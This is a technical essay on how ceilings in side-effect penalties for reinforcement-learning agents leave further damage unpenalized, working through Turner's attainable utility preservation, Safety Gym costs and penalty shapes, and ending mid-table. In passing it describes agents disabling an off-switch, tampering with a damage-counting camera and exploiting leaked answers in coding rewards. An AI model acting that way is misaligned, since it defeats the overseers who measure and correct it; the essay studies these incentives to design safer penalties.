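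This puts the ceiling on gains instead of losses. V(s) is the value of the best available action, so an action that earns at least as much immediate reward as idling can't improve the agent's prospects by much more than the denominator. Its penalty is at most λ/γ, which is close to λ when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Turner notes that the penalty term generally stays at or below λ.

Suppose the agent's best action improves its prospects by 1 point over idling in one situation and by 900 in another. Leaving discounting aside, and with no immediate reward involved, the penalty is λ · 1/1 in the first case and λ · 900/900 in the second. Within a single situation the penalty still separates small gains from large ones, since an action worth 90 where 900 was available is penalized 0.1λ. It doesn't separate them between situations, so an enormous gain in one can be penalized no more than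 a modest gain in another. Turner wanted some of this, because he was worried about penalties that vanish when an already powerful agent gains a little more.

This version doesn't penalize losses. An agent could smash every vase in a house without penalty unless doing so improved its prospects at its own task. The variant restrains power, and protecting vases requires a different penalty.

### Yes/no costs

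Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning usually keep damage out of the reward and report it as a separate number, the cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, November 2019) presented one influential benchmark, Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Each task has a reward function for the work and one or more cost functions for safety. The goal of training is to find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit.

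A cost can be graded, like the force of a collision, or yes/no, with 1 if something happened and 0 if it didn't. A yes/no cost has the lowest possible ceiling, because the first unit of damage reaches it, and it can leave out how many things went wrong. Safety Gym's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, shows the simulator returning a cost for a type of hazard and a total at each step. A robot standing in two danger zones should get a total of 2 if the simulator adds up the zones, and 1 if it only checks whether the robot is in any. The labels "cost_hazards" and "cost" don't show which it does. The quickest way to find out is to put the robot in two zones and check the total.

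The written description of a penalty can leave out its ceiling. The successor benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* attaches costs to touching a pillar, entering a hazard zone, and touching or displacing a vase. Its main text describes the speed cost as the length of the robot's velocity vector, so a designer relying on it would expect the penalty to rise with speed, but a speeding robot incurs a flat cost of 1.

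Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends restricting costs to yes/no signals that some event has occurred, because they make it easier to specify what one wants. The average of a signal that is always 0 or 1 is the share of time steps on which the event happens, so a designer can set a limit such as "on no more than 1 step in 100" without deciding how many points a collision is worth. These costs don't measure how severe each event is, which may be acceptable for a character in a video game.

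The limit adds its own flat stretch. If the expected cost may not exceed 25 per episode, a robot with an expected cost of 20 gains nothing by lowering it to 5. Ray and colleagues consider this natural for safety requirements, which they say generally have a "saturation point". Whether that's reasonable depends on what the cost counts, since twenty brushes against a padded wall may be fine but twenty against a person are not.

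Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, also argue that a limit on expected total cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. A robot that does 1,000 points of damage in one episode out of a hundred has the same expected cost as one that does 10 points in every episode. They propose tracking the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. Twenty separate unsafe steps would then count as 1 and twenty in a row as 20, though both have the same total. This recovers some information about severity from a yes/no signal, but only when more severe events last longer, so a full-speed crash that lasts one step still counts as 1.

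### Each term, each step or the whole episode

The effect of a clip depends heavily on where it is applied in the calculation. Suppose a robot breaks two vases in its first step, breaks one vase and enters a danger zone in its second, and breaks four vases and enters a danger zone in its third. Each broken vase and each entry into a danger zone adds one point of penalty before clipping.

| What the designer clips | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | A fifth vase in step 3 | One vase in a later step |
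|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Each type of damage, at 1 per step | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The sum for each step, at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The episode total, at 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a clip on each type of damage, a robot that has broken one vase in a step can break others in the same step without further penalty, but it still loses a point for entering a danger zone. With a clip on the step's total penalty, entering the zone adds no penalty either. Both limits reset at the next step, so the robot has an incentive to do all its damage at once. Under the clip on the total, it would lose 1 point for breaking all seven vases and entering both zones in a single step, but 3 points for spreading the same damage over three steps.

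The episode clip gives the same total of 3 in this example but creates a much worse incentive. The robot reaches the ceiling during its second step, and nothing it does for the rest of the episode adds to the penalty.

When a penalty is clipped at each step, the total depends on how many steps the controller runs per second. If a robot leans on a fragile pipe for one second, a yes/no penalty of 1 per step adds up to 10 at ten steps per second and 100 at a hundred.

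### When a severe violation cancels other penalties

Some methods don't subtract anything. In Constraints as Terminations, a method for training robots to respect limits, a violation cuts off the robot's future reward with some probability. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, use it to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon. The probability of cutting off the reward at a given step is

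δ = max over i of p_i · clip(x_i / m_i, 0, 1)

Here x_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it stays within the limit, and m_i is a running estimate of the largest excess seen so far in training. The maximum probability p_i is 1 for hard limits such as a fall, and rises to 0.25 during training for soft limits such as walking speed. The factor (1 − δ) multiplies the robot's reward for the step and all the rewards it would earn afterwards.

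The formula contains two ceilings, and the first is the clip. Suppose the robot's speed limit is 0.25 meters per second and the largest excess seen so far is 0.20. A robot moving at 0.35 then has a δ of 0.125. At 0.45, δ reaches 0.25, and going faster doesn't raise it further. Once the running estimate of the largest excess catches up with a new record, an excess of 0.10 produces a smaller δ than before. The second ceiling comes from taking the maximum over limits. As Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out, only the worst violation counts at any step. A robot that is already speeding at the maximum δ can therefore overload its knee joints without raising δ, provided the overload's own δ stays within the soft limits' maximum of 0.25.

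Neither ceiling carries over to the next step. Past violations shrink all later rewards by the same factor, so they don't change how the robot's remaining options compare, and a new violation still removes the same fraction of the remaining reward. But that loss can be small in absolute terms, and it shrinks toward the end of an episode as less reward remains. At a δ of 0.25, a violation loses the robot 25 points when it has 100 still to earn and 1 point when it has 4.

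The more surprising problem concerns the other penalties in the reward. Say the robot earns a task reward r⁺ and loses λψ for drawing electrical or mechanical power ψ. What it collects is

(1 − δ)(r⁺ − λψ) = (1 − δ)r⁺ − λ(1 − δ)ψ

The factor shrinks the power penalty along with the task reward. At a δ of 0.25, each unit of power incurs three-quarters of its full penalty. At a δ of 1, after a hard violation, the power penalty vanishes and the robot has no reason to prefer modest to extreme power use. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues stress that joint power and the restricted quantities are linked in practice. Joint power rises with torque and velocity, which the limits restrict, so the penalty weakens when it is most needed.

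The problem gets worse when the penalties outweigh the task reward, because the robot then scores higher by breaking the rule than by keeping it. With a task reward of 1 and a power penalty of 3, an obedient robot receives −2 for the step. A soft violation at the maximum δ raises this to −1.5, and a hard violation raises it to 0.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues address this problem by making every term of the reward zero or positive. Instead of penalizing power use, they give a reward of exp(−ψ/μ), which is 1 when the robot draws no power and falls toward 0 as it draws more. Breaking a limit can then only reduce the robot's reward, which removes the incentive to do so. Their argument for the rule is algebraic and holds for any reward of this form.

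The remedy also has a ceiling, which the paper accepts: a robot that wastes power can lose no more than the entire power reward. The paper sets μ to half the nominal peak power of a group of joints. Going from zero to half of peak power then reduces the power reward by 0.63 of its maximum, and going from half to full power reduces it by another 0.23, so little remains to lose beyond that. The new form still doesn't penalize power use after a hard violation, because (1 − δ) is zero and multiplies everything.

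The robot nevertheless behaved well in simulation. It spent as little as a tenth as much time violating soft limits as a robot trained without constraints, and it violated no hard limits. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe soft limits as strong preferences enforced with bounded pressure, not as guarantees. That seems suitable for walking speed, but a designer concerned about harm to other people's property would want to know what happens above the clip.

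### A ramp that stops

Language-model training offers a clean example of a graded penalty with a deliberate maximum. It has nothing to do with side effects, since it concerns the length of the model's answers, but the shape is one that a designer of side-effect penalties might easily copy. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a family of language models trained by having each model attempt the same problem 16 times. Successful attempts that run too long lose some reward:

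deduction = X · [clip((e − e₀)/(e₁ − e₀), 0, 1)]^k

The excess e is the proportion by which an attempt is longer than a reference length, which is a chosen percentile of the successful attempts' lengths. The deduction is zero up to e₀, then rises to X at e₁ and stays there. The exponent k is at least 1, and values above 1 make the deduction rise faster as e approaches e₁.

In an invented example, the reference is 10,000 tokens (word fragments), e₀ is 0.1, e₁ is 1.1, k is 2 and X is 0.2. An attempt of 11,000 tokens loses nothing, one of 16,000 loses 0.05, and attempts of 21,000 and 100,000 both lose 0.2. The penalty added by each further token is highest just before 21,000 tokens and zero after that. An upward-bending penalty looks strict on a graph that stops at e₁, and a designer who has tested only moderate damage might expect a far larger penalty for large damage.

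The ceiling makes sense for answer length. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, capping the length penalty at any X below 1 keeps a long correct answer above a wrong one. Without the cap, a long enough correct answer would score below a wrong one. Long answers waste computing time, and a designer may reasonably decide that waste beyond some point isn't worth penalizing further, but few people would say the same about broken vases.

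Two other parts of the formula's set-up leave length unpenalized. First, Xiaomi applies the deduction only to problems on which a large enough share of attempts succeed, to leave the model room to explore the hard ones. Second, the reference comes from the attempts themselves, so if all 16 doubled in length, every excess and every deduction would stay the same.

Xiaomi's reward for some coding tasks puts a ceiling on the penalty for bad conduct, because it multiplies a test result of 0 or 1 by a score for the quality of the solution and a score for the model's conduct during the attempt. A failed attempt gets zero however the model behaved. On the remaining coding tasks, Xiaomi sets the reward to zero when a grader confirms that the model relied on a leaked answer. A model that was going to fail anyway therefore loses no reward by looking for a leaked answer.

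### A procedure for finding ceilings

Anyone who has the code for a reward function can find its ceilings in an afternoon.

1. Copy out the whole calculation, from the measurement of damage to the number that the learning algorithm receives. Work from the code, since descriptions leave things out. Mark every minimum, maximum, clip, yes/no test, division, exponential and multiplication.
2. Beside each mark, write the largest penalty it allows and the amount of damage that gets there. A yes/no test gets there with the first unit. A term of the form 1 − exp(−ψ/μ) never quite arrives, but it is within 5% of its maximum at ψ = 3μ.
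3. Note how long each ceiling lasts: for one step, for the episode, or for as long as the agent runs.
4. For each multiplication, check whether some kind of damage can push the other factor toward zero. If so, that damage cancels whatever the factor multiplies.
5. Calculate the penalty for an action that ends the episode, once with extra damage and once without.
6. Calculate the penalty for the same damage done in one action and spread over several.
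7. Feed 0, 1, 2 and more units of damage through the code, holding everything else fixed, and plot what comes out. Repeat this with a high and a low task reward. A flat stretch that isn't in the notes is a ceiling that the reading missed.

The last step is worth the trouble because ceilings can combine. Take a made-up reward for one step of a delivery robot:

clip(r − 2·min(v, 3) − z, −5, 5)

The robot earns r for its work and breaks v vases, and z is 1 if it stands in any danger zone. Read separately, the terms deduct 2 points for each of the first three vases and 1 point for entering a danger zone. The outer clip can reduce or remove these penalties, although it looks like ordinary protection against extreme numbers. On a step where the robot earns nothing, the third vase lowers the reward by only 1 point, because the clip raises −6 to −5, and standing in a danger zone as well lowers it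 no further. On a step where a delivery earns 10 points, breaking the first two vases doesn't lower the reward, because the clip reduces both the 10 points for breaking none and the 6 points for breaking two to 5.

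## Deciding whether further damage is free

Whether an agent will go on breaking things under a penalty with a ceiling depends on how close its ordinary work brings the penalty to that ceiling, and on how much reward it can get from the task. In 2020 Turner worked out how strong a side-effect penalty has to be for an agent to settle on a reasonable plan. His analysis doesn't deal with ceilings, but it is easy to apply to them.

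### Hours and dollars

Turner gives each complete plan a score:

utility(plan) − impact(plan)/R

Utility measures how well the plan does at the task, and impact measures how much it changes the world. R is the amount of impact that cancels one unit of utility. Dividing impact by R is the same as multiplying it by a penalty weight λ = 1/R, so a larger R means a lighter penalty. For a reinforcement-learning agent, utility is the discounted task reward over the whole run, and impact is the discounted sum of the unweighted penalties.

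Suppose plan B has both more utility and more impact than plan A. Subtracting one score from the other shows that B wins exactly when

R > [impact(B) − impact(A)] / [utility(B) − utility(A)]

Turner illustrates this theorem with odd jobs. Pay stands for utility and hours stand for impact, so 1/R is the value of an hour of the worker's time. He asks what someone whose time is worth $11.25 an hour should do. The last column adds a worker whose time is worth less.

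| Job | Pay | Hours | Score at $11.25 an hour | Score at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mow a lawn | $20 | 1 | 8.75 | 15 |
| Deliver newspapers | $45 | 4 | 0 | 25 |
| Tend a garden | $15 | 1 | 3.75 | 10 |

The newspaper route takes three more hours than mowing the lawn and pays $25 more, which is $8.33 for each extra hour. For a worker who could do either, the route is the best job only when an hour is worth less than $8.33, or in Turner's terms when R exceeds 3/25. The route's average pay of $11.25 an hour is not the right threshold, because the worker could mow the lawn instead.

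Gardening takes as long as mowing and pays less, so mowing is the better job no matter how much an hour is worth. Turner calls a plan like gardening "dominated".

### The careful plan as the gardening job

In the omelette example, the careful plan, which spares the wine glass, is worth 49.9 points, and the careless one is worth 50. Under unreachability both have an impact of 1, so the theorem's threshold is

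R > (1 − 1)/(50 − 49.9) = 0

Every exchange rate is above zero, so the careless plan wins at all of them. The careful plan is dominated, just as gardening is.

A hard limit on impact fails for the same reason. Turner also considers an agent that picks the highest-utility plan among those whose impact is at most a limit R. If R is below 1, the robot is not allowed to cook. If R is 1 or more, both plans are allowed and the robot picks the one with utility 50.

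When further damage adds exactly zero to the penalty, adjusting the weight won't help, so the designer has to change the measure or the baseline.

### When the penalty still rises a little

Many penalties flatten without going completely flat, and then the weight may or may not be able to help. The theorem gives a way to find out. Let the careful plan be worth U points more than doing nothing, and let it add D to the unweighted penalty. Let the careless plan gain a further g points and add a further Δ to the penalty. The agent does the job carefully when

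g/Δ < λ < U/D

The agent does the extra damage if the weight is below the lower limit, and gives up the job if it is above the upper limit. If the lower limit is higher than the upper one, no weight produces the careful plan. Rearranging shows that a suitable weight exists only if Δ/D is larger than g/U, so the extra damage has to raise the penalty by a larger proportion than it raises the task score.

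That requirement can be easy to meet. Smashing the glass improves the robot's score by 0.2%, so if the penalty rose by even 1% when the glass broke, a designer could still find a penalty weight that protects the glass. A measure whose graph looks level at the top may still rise enough, so the graph's appearance alone isn't a reason to reject it.

The requirement gets harder to meet as the job itself requires more damage. For example, an agent with a relative reachability penalty might have a job worth 50 points that requires breaking some vases. Another vase is in the way, and breaking it would save 1.5 points.

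| Vases the job requires breaking | Penalty for those | Penalty added by the spare vase | λ must be above | λ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.0625 | 24 | 57.1 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.0313 | 48 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.0156 | 96 | 51.6 |

With one required break, almost any sensible weight works. With four, the designer has to hit a narrow range, and with five there is no range left. The measure is the same in every row and it never goes flat, so nobody could learn from the formula alone whether the spare vase is safe. (If there were several spare vases, the designer would have to repeat the comparison for breaking them in batches.)

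### How much room a catastrophe needs

A designer rarely knows the right weight beforehand. Turner suggests starting with a very small R, at which the agent does nothing, and raising it slowly until the agent becomes useful. But a catastrophic plan might become the best one before a reasonable plan does, or soon after.

He therefore asks for a buffer. Suppose a reasonable plan is sure to have become optimal by the time the exchange rate R reaches a certain level. The plans are α-buffered if no catastrophe could become optimal until R is at least 1 + α times that level. With a 2-buffer, the designer can raise R to three times that level before a catastrophe could become optimal.

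Turner gives a simple condition that guarantees this when utility lies between 0 and 1:

impact of smallest catastrophe / impact of largest reasonable plan ≥ (1 + α) / utility spread

The utility spread is the utility of the best plan the designer would accept minus that of the worst. The denominator on the left excludes dominated plans. In his example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the spread is 0.3. Then 10 × 0.3 = 3, which gives α = 2.

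The reasoning is easier to see if the largest reasonable plan has an impact of 1. The best acceptable plan has at least 0.3 more utility than any unacceptably poor one, so by the theorem it beats all the poor ones once R exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The smallest catastrophe has an impact of 10 and can gain at most 1 unit of utility over doing nothing, so it can't become optimal until R reaches 10, three times the first threshold. If the designer also knows that the worst acceptable plan has a utility of 0.4, a catastrophe can gain at most 0.6 over that plan and adds at least 9 to its impact. It then can't become optimal until R reaches 15, which is 4.5 times the first threshold.

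This argument depends largely on utility being bounded. One reader asked Turner about a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which an agent would choose under any ordinary weighting of impact against utility. Turner answered that utility can't exceed 1, but a designer whose task reward has no upper limit can't give that answer.

### What a ceiling does to the buffer

A ceiling C applies to catastrophes as well. No plan can have an impact above C, so if catastrophes must have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, reasonable plans may use at most C/10. For other numbers the limit is

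impact of largest reasonable plan ≤ C × utility spread / (1 + α)

Unreachability fails this test badly when the job does anything irreversible. It assigns the same impact to making the omelette and burning down the kitchen, so the ratio is 1 instead of 10.

Relative reachability does only a little better. If the job requires breaking one vase, which has an impact of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, the ratio stays below 2 however large the catastrophe. With a spread of 0.3, the left side of the condition would have to be at least 3.3 to guarantee any buffer.

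Attainable utility with random rewards easily satisfies the condition in theory, because in a room with a hundred vases the first break has an impact of about 10^−30 and the ceiling is near 0.5. But an impact that small is far below a computer's usual rounding error, so in practice an agent penalized this way would get a penalty of zero for the first break and for dozens after it.

A ceiling on each action, like the one that scaling puts on attainable utility preservation, causes a different problem. Suppose a job takes 200 moves, each with an unweighted penalty of 0.01. Ignoring discounting, the job has a total impact of 2, while a single action that destroys everything has an impact of at most 1. A long, careful job can therefore count as more impactful than a quick catastrophe, which is the reverse of what the designer needs.

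A buffer measures only how far apart two exchange rates are, so a designer can meet the buffer condition and still start with a rate that isn't below both of them. Turner sets this gap as an exercise for his readers. He proposes measuring impact in units of some trivial act, such as making one paperclip, and increasing the allowance by one unit at a time. He admits that any estimate of the ratio will be informal, but he thinks an informal estimate of the right quantity is better than assuming that the penalty is probably severe enough.

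### A ceiling the agent would never choose to reach

Turner's 2018 proposal for attainable utility preservation contains a good argument that some ceilings do no harm, although ceilings have looked like defects so far.

In that version, task utility lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. The penalty for any other action is

PENALTY / (N × ImpactUnit)

ImpactUnit is the penalty for a trivial reference action, such as making a paperclip, and N is the number of these units the designer allows. By Turner's Corollary 1, the agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty is greater than 1. Penalties are never negative, so later actions cannot reduce the total. A plan that contains such an action therefore has a total penalty above 1. Its utility is at most 1, so it scores below zero. Doing nothing scores at least zero, so the agent prefers that.

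The unscaled penalty in this proposal has a ceiling of 1, because it is a weighted sum of changes in quantities between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to at most 1. Turner's worked examples use N = 1 and an ImpactUnit of 0.5, which puts the scaled ceiling at 2. In one, an agent gains a utility of 1 by knocking over a bucket and painting a square. This puts one of four auxiliary goals out of reach, so the penalty is 1/4 and the scaled penalty is 1/2. That is less than the utility gained, so the agent paints the square. In another, an agent expects with 95% probability that a human will shut it down. Disabling the off-switch would raise three attainable utilities from 0 to 1 in the cases where it would have been shut down, so the penalty is 0.95 and the scaled penalty is 1.9. No task offers enough utility to offset that, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

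The agent stops accepting plans at 1, before the penalty reaches its ceiling of 2, where further destruction would add nothing. The flat part of the penalty therefore covers only plans that the agent would reject anyway, so it doesn't matter that the penalty fails to rank them. In general, a ceiling is harmless in this way if λC is greater than the most the agent could gain over doing nothing.

The argument holds for only some of the ways an agent's penalty can reach its ceiling.

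The argument fails when the task itself requires damage up to the ceiling. Corollary 1 then rules out the task along with everything else. Lowering the weight until the robot makes the omelette also lowers the ceiling below the task's utility, so the wine glass is unprotected again. The argument can work only if the task requires less damage than the ceiling. Suppose a task has a utility of 1 and requires breaking one vase, under relative reachability with a weight of 1.5. The penalty is 0.75, so the agent does the task. Breaking every other vase as well would bring the penalty close to 1.5, which is more than any plan is worth.

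After an accident, the outcome depends on the baseline. With a fixed starting-state baseline, doing nothing no longer has a penalty of zero, so the proof loses one of its premises. If the agent instead compares each action with doing nothing from where it now stands, as in Turner's proposal, standing still has no new penalty and further damage does. (The proposal also charges an agent for past penalties whenever it acts again, which can leave it idle after a bad accident.)

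The baseline matters in the same way for events that the agent didn't cause, such as the sushi dinner.

Even where the argument holds, it holds only for a given penalty weight. Turner advises loosening the penalty until the agent is useful, but this lowers the scaled ceiling. In his examples, raising N from 1 to 2 lowers the ceiling from 2 to 1. No scaled penalty can then exceed 1, so Corollary 1 rules out nothing. It also ruled out nothing in the grid-world experiments of Turner and colleagues, because λ had to stay below the reward for reaching the goal.

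Real agents may not behave as the proof assumes. Corollary 1 is about a planner that maximizes its score and foresees the consequences of its actions. An agent that doesn't foresee that an action will break something underestimates the penalty and may well take the action. Turner himself has since warned against assuming that agents trained on a reward come to pursue that reward. For a trained agent, the corollary describes only what the penalty favors, so the agent's actual behavior has to be tested.

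### The penalty that is always 1.01

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a problem with results of this kind. A penalty of 1.01 for every action except doing nothing has a ceiling, and each of those actions reaches it. By Corollary 1, an agent with this penalty will never cause a catastrophe, but only because it will never do anything.

Shah observed that this useless penalty met all of Turner's requirements for a good impact measure, except possibly one that asked for a natural underlying concept. He later thought it might meet that one too, since "anything other than inaction counts" is a fairly natural idea. He concluded that the list should also require that the agent can still do useful work. He thought it was hard for a measure to be independent of human values, safe and useful at once, and that researchers on impact measures had neglected usefulness.

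Turner replied that nobody had yet named a goal that his agent couldn't pursue in some low-impact way. He said the penalty ruled out only certain methods. Shah offered a possible counterexample, in which nearly every action makes people slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Nearly every action would then change what the agent can attain, and so bring a penalty. Turner accepted that this might be true.

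Shah is right that Corollary 1 counts in favor of any sufficiently harsh penalty, so a designer can't use it to show that a penalty is good. A high ceiling can still work in some cases, such as the painting agent above, which does its job and leaves the switch alone. Unlike Shah's agent, it faces a penalty for its job that is smaller than the job's utility. A designer who relies on a high ceiling therefore has to check that λC is more than any plan could gain and that λD is less than the job is worth. Under Shah's penalty D equals C, so no job can pass both checks.

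### Hanging for a sheep as for a lamb

Economists have studied the same problem in criminal law. George Stigler, in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), pointed out that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand. He called the missing incentive marginal deterrence. Steven Shavell's *A Note on Marginal Deterrence* (1992) analyzes people who choose between harmful acts of different severity. Someone who will commit one of the acts despite the law still has a reason to pick the milder one if its expected punishment is lighter.

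The comparison holds for the central arithmetic. Once a thief has decided to steal, or a robot has decided to cook, only the additional punishment or penalty affects what either does next. Lawmakers also work under a maximum punishment. If they want a gap between theft and murder, they have to make the punishment for theft lighter, which deters fewer thieves. Similarly, a designer has to keep the penalty for ordinary jobs below C/10 so that further damage can still add to it.

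Criminal punishment and an agent's penalty differ in other respects. A thief weighs the chance of getting caught, whereas a program computes the agent's penalty at every step, though only for damage that the measure registers. Prisons are also expensive, which is one reason to keep sentences short. Raising the agent's penalty takes no extra money, and its only drawback is that the agent then declines to do some work.

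Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is about people and firms that can cause more harm than they could ever pay for. A firm with $1 million loses $1 million whether it causes $1 million of harm or $100 million, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger accident. An agent at its penalty ceiling is in a similar position, but raising its penalty weight doesn't have the same effect as giving the firm more assets. If the firm has $10 million, its liability keeps rising until the harm reaches $10 million. A heavier penalty weight raises the agent's ceiling, but the penalty still stops rising at the same amount of damage, which for the omelette robot is the first egg. Anyone who reasons from liability law will therefore expect too much from a heavier weight.

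### Checklist

The quantities U, D, g and Δ are the ones defined above, all measured relative to doing nothing or to the careful plan.

1. Write down the plan the agent should follow. Work out U, what it gains over doing nothing, and D, what it adds to the unweighted penalty.
2. List plans that do more damage and gain more, including ones that break everything in reach. Work out g and Δ for each. If Δ is zero for any of them, that damage is free at every weight. Change the measure or the baseline and start again.
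3. Find the highest g/Δ on the list and compare it with U/D. Choose a weight between them. If there is no room between them, the measure is too flat for this job, even if it never quite reaches a ceiling.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 from a state in which the agent has already had an accident, and from one in which somebody else has caused a large change. If doing nothing has a penalty in these states, subtract it from the penalties of the other plans.
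5. In each of these states, compare λC with the most the agent could gain over doing nothing. If λC is larger and doing nothing adds no penalty, the agent has no reason to go as far as the ceiling.
6. Estimate the impact of the smallest outcome that would count as a catastrophe, and divide it by the impact of the largest ordinary job. With a utility spread of 0.3, a result of 10 gives a 2-buffer, and a result below 3.3 guarantees none.
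7. Go through the list again whenever someone lowers the weight, raises the task reward or gives the agent a job that requires more damage.

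## Choosing the shape of the penalty

A designer who has settled on a way to count damage still has to choose how fast the penalty grows with the count. Let h be the number of units of damage so far, say broken plates, and suppose that every unit is equally bad. Four simple shapes show the range of choices:

- clipped: min(h, 10)
- levelling off: 10(1 − e^(−h/10))
- linear: h
- quadratic: h²/10

The first two penalties have a ceiling of 10. The clipped penalty reaches it at the tenth plate, and the levelling-off penalty only approaches it. The comparisons below are calculated from these formulas, with a penalty weight of 1 unless stated otherwise.

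### The first plate and the hundred-and-first

| Shape | Cost of the 1st unit | Cost of the 11th | Cost of the 101st |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Levelling off | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.00004 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic | 0.1 | 2.1 | 20.1 |

The quadratic penalty is convex, so each unit of damage adds more to the penalty than the one before. It strongly deters a robot from breaking a hundred-and-first plate but only weakly from breaking the first. Suppose a robot saves time worth 0.5 points for each plate it breaks, and there are 30 plates. Under the linear penalty it breaks none. Under the quadratic penalty it breaks two or three, because the first adds only 0.1 to the penalty and the second 0.3. Under either penalty with a ceiling, a robot that plans ahead breaks all 30, since it gains 15 points and loses at most 10.

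Adding a linear term corrects the low penalty on the first units of damage. With h + h²/10, the 1st, 11th and 101st units add 1.1, 3.1 and 21.1 to the penalty, and the robot leaves every plate alone. An exponential penalty such as 10(e^(h/10) − 1) starts at a reasonable level without an added linear term, with 1.05 for the 1st unit and 2.9 for the 11th, but it adds about 23,000 for the 101st.

A convex penalty also has to be applied to the total damage. If the program squares the damage of each step separately, a robot that breaks a hundred plates, one per step, gets a penalty of 0.1 for each, or 10 altogether, instead of 1,000. Dividing the work among several robots has a similar effect. If ten robots each break ten plates and the program counts each robot's damage separately, their penalties add up to 100. Under a linear penalty, dividing the damage among steps or robots doesn't change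 the total penalty.

### A certain loss or a small chance of disaster

So far the robot has known what it would break. Now suppose it must choose between a plan that causes 10 units of damage for certain and one with a 10% chance of causing 100 units and a 90% chance of causing none. Both plans cause 10 units on average.

| Shape | 10 units for certain | 10% chance of 100 units | Chance of disaster at which the plans tie |
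|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| Levelling off | 6.3 | 1 | 63% |
| Linear | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Quadratic | 10 | 100 | 1% |

The two middle columns give expected penalties, and the agent prefers the plan with the lower one. With a ceiling, it prefers the gamble. The clipped penalty is 10 for both 10 units and 100 units, so the agent would accept even a 99% chance of the disaster to avoid the certain loss. With the linear penalty, the agent is indifferent when the chance of disaster is 10%. With the quadratic penalty, it avoids the gamble unless that chance is below 1%.

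A ceiling can therefore do harm before the agent gets near it. The robot in this example has broken nothing yet, but the ceiling already affects which plan it picks.

These figures are correct only if the program applies the formula to the actual damage in each outcome and then averages the results. If it averages the damage first and then squares the average, both plans get a penalty of 10²/10 = 10, and the quadratic penalty no longer discourages the gamble. This mistake is easy to make because many learning systems store predicted averages.

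### What a ceiling is good for

The usual reason to limit a reward or penalty is to keep learning stable. A neural network that learns to predict rewards adjusts itself more after a larger error, so a sudden −1,000 can undo much of what it learned from thousands of ordinary steps. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) trained one system on many Atari games whose scores differed greatly in scale. They clipped positive rewards at 1 and negative ones at −1, which let them use the same learning rate for every game. They also noted that clipping prevents the agent from telling large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but with clipping the agent receives 1 for either.

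Stable learning doesn't strictly need a ceiling, though. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) replaced reward clipping with a method that keeps rescaling the network's targets as it learns, without hurting overall performance on the Atari games. A designer can often rescale a penalty in the same way, which preserves the difference between breaking ten plates and breaking a hundred.

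Measurement errors are a better reason for a ceiling. Suppose a camera counts broken plates, and in one step out of 10,000 a shadow makes it report 1,000. The false reading adds 0.001 to the expected penalty per step under the clipped shape, 0.1 under the linear one and 10 under the quadratic one. If the shadows fall in one corner of the kitchen, the robot with the quadratic penalty will stay out of that corner even if it has to leave most of its work undone. A heavy penalty also gives a robot more to gain by tampering with the camera. A robot that has broken a hundred plates could cover the lens to avoid a penalty of 1,000 under the quadratic shape, but only 10 under the clipped one.

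The remaining argument concerns tiny probabilities of vast harm. If an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a million units of damage, its expected penalty is 0.00000001 when clipped, 0.001 when linear and 100 when quadratic. The quadratic agent would therefore break 31 plates for certain rather than take that chance.

Nearly everything an agent does carries such chances. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give the example of lifting a finger, which can disturb the weather and eventually change which people are born. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such a sensitive environment, a heavily penalized agent won't act at all, and that lowering the penalty's weight until it acts can also allow real side effects. They add that the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because they foresee more of these remote consequences. A convex penalty gives disproportionate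 weight to the largest of these consequences.

But with a single ceiling on the whole penalty, one large change can leave all other changes unpenalized. Naiff and Goel recount a thought experiment about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth's motion and so shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The shifted orbits alone would bring the penalty to its ceiling, so killing everyone would add nothing. Limiting the penalty for each kind of change separately would still let other kinds of change add to the total, but once one kind reached its limit, more of it would add nothing. Naiff and Goel also describe a measure that counts only the largest change among many features of the world. Under that measure too, once the orbits have shifted, no smaller change adds anything.

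### What it costs

The argument against a ceiling is that once the penalty reaches it, further harm adds nothing to the penalty, however large the weight. A less obvious advantage of linear and convex penalties is that they allow a wider range of workable weights when the task itself is destructive.

Suppose a demolition robot has a job worth 50 points that requires breaking 20 units, and breaking a 21st would save it 1.5 points. The penalty weight has to be high enough that the robot leaves the 21st unit intact, and low enough that it still takes the job.

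| Shape | Penalty for the 20 | Penalty added by the 21st | Weight must be above | Weight must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 10 | 0 | no weight is enough | 5 |
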